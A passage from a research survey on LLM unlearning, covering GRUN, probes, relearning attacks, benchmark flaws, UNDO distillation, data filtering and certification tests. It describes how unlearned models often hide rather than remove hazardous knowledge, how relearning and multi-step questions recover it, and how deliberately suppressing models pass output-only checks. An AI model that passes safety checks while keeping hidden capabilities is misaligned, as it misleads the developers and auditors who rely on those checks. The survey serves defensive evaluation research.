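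The study builds its own method, GRUN, on the idea that if unlearned models detect and suppress anyway, a developer might as well train separate parts for the two jobs. For a hidden representation h, GRUN computes

h_new = h + g(h) · φ(h)

where φ(h) is a learned shift that disrupts the answer and g(h) is the gate, which training pushes toward 1 on the forget set and toward 0 on the retain set. The original weights stay frozen, and the added parts amount to less than 0.05% of the model's size. When Llama had to unlearn a tenth of TOFU, GRUN trained with the NPO loss cut the overlap with the right answers to 0.03, compared with 0.20 for ordinary NPO. Average performance on other questions was 0.86 instead of 0.74, and training took 0.38 GPU hours instead of 7.93.

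Everything the model learned is still in those frozen weights, yet GRUN scores better on the usual measure of forgetting than a method meant to remove knowledge. It also passes the quantization test, with the overlap staying at about 0.02 or below after rounding for the versions trained with GA and NPO losses. Passing that test therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge, although failing it does show that the knowledge is still there.

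Ren and colleagues later found in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* that a malicious deletion request could degrade the model for ordinary users by tying the unlearning signal to common words. They also proposed a way to limit the effect.

### Results from 2026

The 2024 experiments tested the methods then available. Designers of newer methods have become more careful about what they claim. *SAUL* (2026), for example, describes a method that stops unlearning once the model meets a set criterion for forgetting, and warns that a model meeting such a criterion can still reveal the knowledge after relearning.

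In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked for forgotten answers inside the model. They trained a replacement output layer, called a probe, to write out answers from the hidden representations at each layer. They trained it on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe a few layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, most methods left more of the knowledge in the hidden representations than appeared in the output. RMU did badly on hazardous biology, although Li and colleagues had found little when they probed it with simple classifiers that only chose among given answers.

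Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that such hiding is possible. The last layer of a model multiplies the hidden representation by a matrix W to get a score for every token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if W turns a shift in some direction into an equal change in every score, information stored along that direction cannot affect the output. If the changes differ from equal by at most ε, the information about the answer that reaches the output that way is at most ε² times the variance of the signal stored there. The amount of information about the answer in the hidden representation has a lower bound that doesn't depend on W.

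The proof doesn't establish that real unlearning methods work this way, and the probes leave some doubt. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run a probe on a model that had never learned the data. TOFU's 400 forget questions cover only 20 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the probe could have learned facts about an author during its own training that helped it on the test. The leakage is probably real in many cases, but its size is uncertain without a baseline like those used by Deeb and Roger and by Chen and colleagues.

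The paper's own method, PARS, trains the model to resist such probes. After a short relearning attack on news articles, PARS scored 26.8 for reciting the text, while the best competing method scored 39.5 (lower is better). On TOFU, it did no better than NPO after relearning. With 64 answers sampled for each news question instead of one, the PARS model still scored 80.6 for leakage, compared with 96.4 for the original model.

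Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, posted in May, offer an explanation of why relearning is so fast. Hidden representations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is about

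1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. When relearning has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the representation before computing the unlearning loss. MCU helps only a little on its own. It works best combined with CIR, an existing technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradient, and with a loss that pushes parts of each layer away from their original outputs. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about cyberattacks. The original model got 57.6% right. After unlearning with that loss alone and then retraining, the model scored 55.8%. Adding MCU lowered this to 52.0%, adding CIR instead lowered it to 37.2%, and adding both lowered it to 31.6%. The combined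 method barely lowered the score on a general exam, from 65.1% to 64.7%. On dates of historical events, the model scored 68.4% before unlearning and 30.9% after unlearning with the combined method and retraining.

These are pre-trained facts, and the scores are not far above guessing, so the 88% recovery from 2024 no longer describes the best methods. Those methods disrupt hidden representations, as RMU does, rather than building on GA. The SoK paper's taxonomy would class them as intended to suppress knowledge, so the methods that have done best so far on the test designed to detect removal are ones that supposedly don't attempt it.

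It is less clear that Xiao and colleagues' method removes any knowledge. By their formula, changes to the minor components take much longer to reverse, but an attacker who trained the model for long enough would eventually reverse them. They argue separately that the attacker's training signal would average out along those directions however long the attack went on. Both arguments rest on a simplified model of training. They did not test whether the unlearning survives quantization.

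## How could one show that knowledge has been removed?

Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Ren and colleagues describe four widely used benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RWKU. Only TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison.

### What the benchmarks measure

To use TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They also fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the authors to be kept, to get a retrained model for comparison. TOFU's main score uses the truth ratio, which measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers leave out the retrained model and count a failure to give the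 right answer as forgetting.

MUSE uses real news articles and books, which researchers also add to the model by fine-tuning. Three of its six criteria test forgetting: whether the model recites the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. The other three test the model's utility and how well unlearning works on larger forget sets and over successive requests. MUSE compares the attacker's success with that on the retrained model, but for recitation and question answering it treats a lower score as better.

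WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and RWKU tests knowledge of 200 famous people with fill-in-the-blank items, ordinary questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt. Models learn this material in pre-training, so retraining one without it would be very expensive. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is hard to know what score an unlearned model should get. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model that knew no hazardous biology could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

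### How a refusal can beat the retrained model

Three kinds of score are common. Word overlap, usually measured with a version of ROUGE, is the share of the words in the right answer that also appear in the model's answer. Answer probability is the average probability the model gives to each successive token of the right answer. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well.

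Suppose the right answer to a question is "The author was born in Porto, Portugal". A retrained model might infer a birthplace from the author's name and answer "The author was born in Lisbon, Portugal". Six of the seven words match the right answer, so the overlap is 0.86, even though the answer is wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" scores 0. If a lower score means better forgetting, the refusal ranks above the retrained model's answer, even though unlearning is supposed to imitate the retrained model. A model that retains the town and answers only "Porto" scores 0.14, so it also ranks above the retrained model.

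Ren and colleagues also criticize most current tests for looking at only one answer per question, normally the model's most probable answer. If a model gives the right town a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, such a test always records a wrong answer, but ten random samples would include the right one about 97% of the time.

They also object to adding knowledge by fine-tuning just before the test. Models tend to lose recently added knowledge during any further training, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. Deeb and Roger's low recovery rates for fine-tuned birthdays also suggest this. Fine-tuning on a small invented dataset can itself lower utility, which makes it hard to isolate the damage from unlearning.

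Studies often test whether unlearning preserves utility under conditions that are too favorable. TOFU's retain set closely resembles its forget set, but a developer can't prepare a similarly matched retain set for a deletion request that hasn't been made yet. Benchmarks also measure utility with a few question sets, whereas companies run much broader tests before a release. Most studies use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

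### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning* (NeurIPS 2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues tested the metrics on models whose training history they knew. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of TOFU facts, presented in different formats and wordings, and 30 versions on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts. They judged each metric by the probability that it ranks a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

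They then took about 400 unlearned models and examined those that a metric judged to have forgotten, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility. One check was whether the score jumped after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The other was relearning, scored as

R = (rise in the retrained model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score)

with a maximum of 1. If training on the forget set raises the retrained model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.5, and the metric had probably missed some surviving knowledge.

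| Metric | Detecting knowledge | 4-bit rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (by loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer's opening a tester must supply before the model completes the rest, did best overall. Membership inference was good at detecting knowledge, but rounding often reversed its result, which is a problem for MUSE's privacy criterion. These results come from one small model and facts it learned in fine-tuning, so the metrics might rank differently for knowledge from pre-training.

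Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods. GA combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97 for forgetting, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. But its privacy score was close to zero, because if a text is much less familiar to a model than to the retrained model, that is also evidence that the model was altered. SimNPO scored 0.32 for forgetting and came first overall. The ranking changed considerably under other ways of combining the scores.

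Better scoring won't reveal remaining knowledge if unlearning can easily block the test questions. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) first test what a model knows, then generate increasingly complex questions to use after unlearning. Some refer to a person by another name, while others require several steps, such as finding the capital of the country where an author was born. The multi-step questions recovered facts that seemed forgotten and exposed failures that other benchmarks missed. Direct questions mostly used dominant pathways in the models, which unlearning tends to disrupt, while multi-step questions often used alternative pathways that remained intact.

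### When the outputs match

A tester could always add more questions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the ideal case, where a model reproduces the retrained model's outputs almost perfectly.

They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and made Korean the forget set. Their retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then trained the original model to match the retrained model's output probabilities on both languages, and did the same with a third model that started from random weights. In both cases the KL divergence from the retrained model fell nearly to zero.

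Next, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The original model, which had learned to imitate ignorance of Korean, relearned the language quickly. The model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the retrained model. This happened at every learning rate, and again in a second experiment with addition and subtraction as the retain set and multiplication and division as the forget set.

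The two imitators had the same teacher and differed only in their starting weights, so the original model's advantage must have come from something its old weights still held. Both imitators come about equally close to satisfying Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning, and no definition based on outputs alone can distinguish them. Yoon and colleagues' stricter definition allows researchers to measure the distance from the retrained model in either parameters or behavior, but the behavioral version cannot distinguish the two imitators either.

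One way to strengthen such a definition would be to require that the models also stay alike after the same further training:

D(T(θ_u), T(θ*)) ≤ τ for every training run T in an agreed set

Here θ_u and θ* are the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models, D is the distance between the models' outputs after the training, and τ is the tolerance. The original model in the Korean experiment would fail this test. A model that passed could still fail under a training run outside the agreed set, but the developer would at least have made a claim that others could try to refute. Korean and multiplication are broad skills, so it is unclear how far Lee and colleagues' result applies to a single fact.

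### Copying the model without its hidden knowledge

The randomly initialized model relearned slowly, which suggests using distillation to get closer to removal. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. If the teacher suppresses its Korean, those outputs contain little Korean for the student to learn.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: GA with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. After distillation into a model with random weights, relearning was much slower with all three methods, and in some cases nearly as slow as for the retrained model. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, while the MaxEnt teacher solved 80% and 1.3%.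 A student is therefore likely to inherit both its teacher's poor forgetting and its lost utility.

Training a student from random weights requires a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts with an unlearned model and damages a copy of it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, α controls how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. For a weight of 0.40, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.5, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The developer then distills the undamaged unlearned model into the copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retain set or has gone through the pre-training data once. A larger α slows relearning, but the repair takes more compute.

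At its strongest, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80% of the computation, a modest saving for anyone who can't afford retraining. The saving in labeling may matter more, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, while clean retraining requires finding all the relevant documents. Companies that already distill large models into cheaper ones could also unlearn first at little extra cost.

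These figures come from very small models. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a broad exam by an average of 4.88%. Competing methods offered a similar balance between robustness and utility. The researchers suspect that the distillation was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the pre-training data. Testing this explanation would take far more computing power.

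### Leaving the material out of training

A model that never learned something shows how an unlearned model should behave under a relearning test. O'Brien and colleagues built such models at a larger scale, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier to review. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

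Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden representations much as RMU does, but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

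The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on a 1,000-question test when O'Brien and colleagues supplied, with each question, a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defense the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract. A test of removal must therefore keep the answer out of the prompt.

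Filtering may also work less well for skills than for facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On a test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still solved far more than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

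*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) helps explain the small effect. Moonshot built the new model on the existing K3 base, removed security material only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, and kept the general programming tasks. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training was therefore still available, and better programming probably made the model better at hacking too. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models, so scale may also have contributed.

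### Certifying without a retrained model

In practice a developer has no retrained model to compare with, since having one would make unlearning unnecessary. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung studied how much a developer can establish without one. They taught invented facts to small open models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, in 45 runs. For each run they also trained a matching model without the forget set, to check their tests against. They used several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models.

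Even a comparison with the retrained model can mislead if it uses only the wordings that appeared in training. Candidates that looked adequate in such a comparison had an average loss 2.82 lower on reworded forget facts than on facts never learned. Loss is logarithmic, so this is roughly a seventeenfold difference in probability.

Yang and Yeung's own test needs a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. For a fact x, it calculates

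Δ(x) = loss of the unlearned model on x − loss of the earlier model on x

It does this for the forget set and for similar invented facts that no model has ever learned, always in new wordings. If Δ is systematically lower for the forget set, the candidate still holds some of the knowledge. The never-learned facts are needed for comparison because unlearning can damage a model generally and raise its loss on everything.

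The number of never-learned facts has to be large enough for the test to work at all. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, the strongest possible result is that every forgotten fact has a lower Δ than every never-learned one. The chance of this happening by luck is

1 / C(m+n, m)

where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m+n. With 20 candidates and an overall error rate of 5%, the test can reject a candidate only if this chance is at most 0.05/20, or 1 in 400. Four facts of each kind give 1 in 70, so every candidate would pass regardless of how much it remembered. Yang and Yeung used 16 never-learned facts, which gives 1 in 4,845.

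In a separate check of 45 runs, the test rejected the model that had unlearned nothing every time and accepted the retrained model 44 times. It rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Only 28% of those that passed were as unfamiliar with the forget set as with never-learned facts, allowing for normal variation between retrainings. On TOFU it rejected every candidate, which Yang and Yeung attribute to the test working only for certain kinds of facts.

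To certify a candidate, they also set fixed limits on the damage to other knowledge and on how far the model ended up from the original after relearning the forget set. These limits were wrong, because the retrained model itself met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 runs. After resetting the limits to match what retrained models achieve, they could certify a candidate in 15 runs and abstained in the other 30. But choosing the new limits required retrained models, so a developer without one could use the initial test but not this form of certification.

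Deliberate suppression can also defeat the checks. Yang and Yeung made models that subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers and changed nothing else. In 12 of the 45 runs, these models passed every check that used only outputs. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their claims to methods that were not designed to pass the test. The certificate identifies which of a given set of candidates is closest to retraining, and they do not claim that it satisfies a right to erasure.
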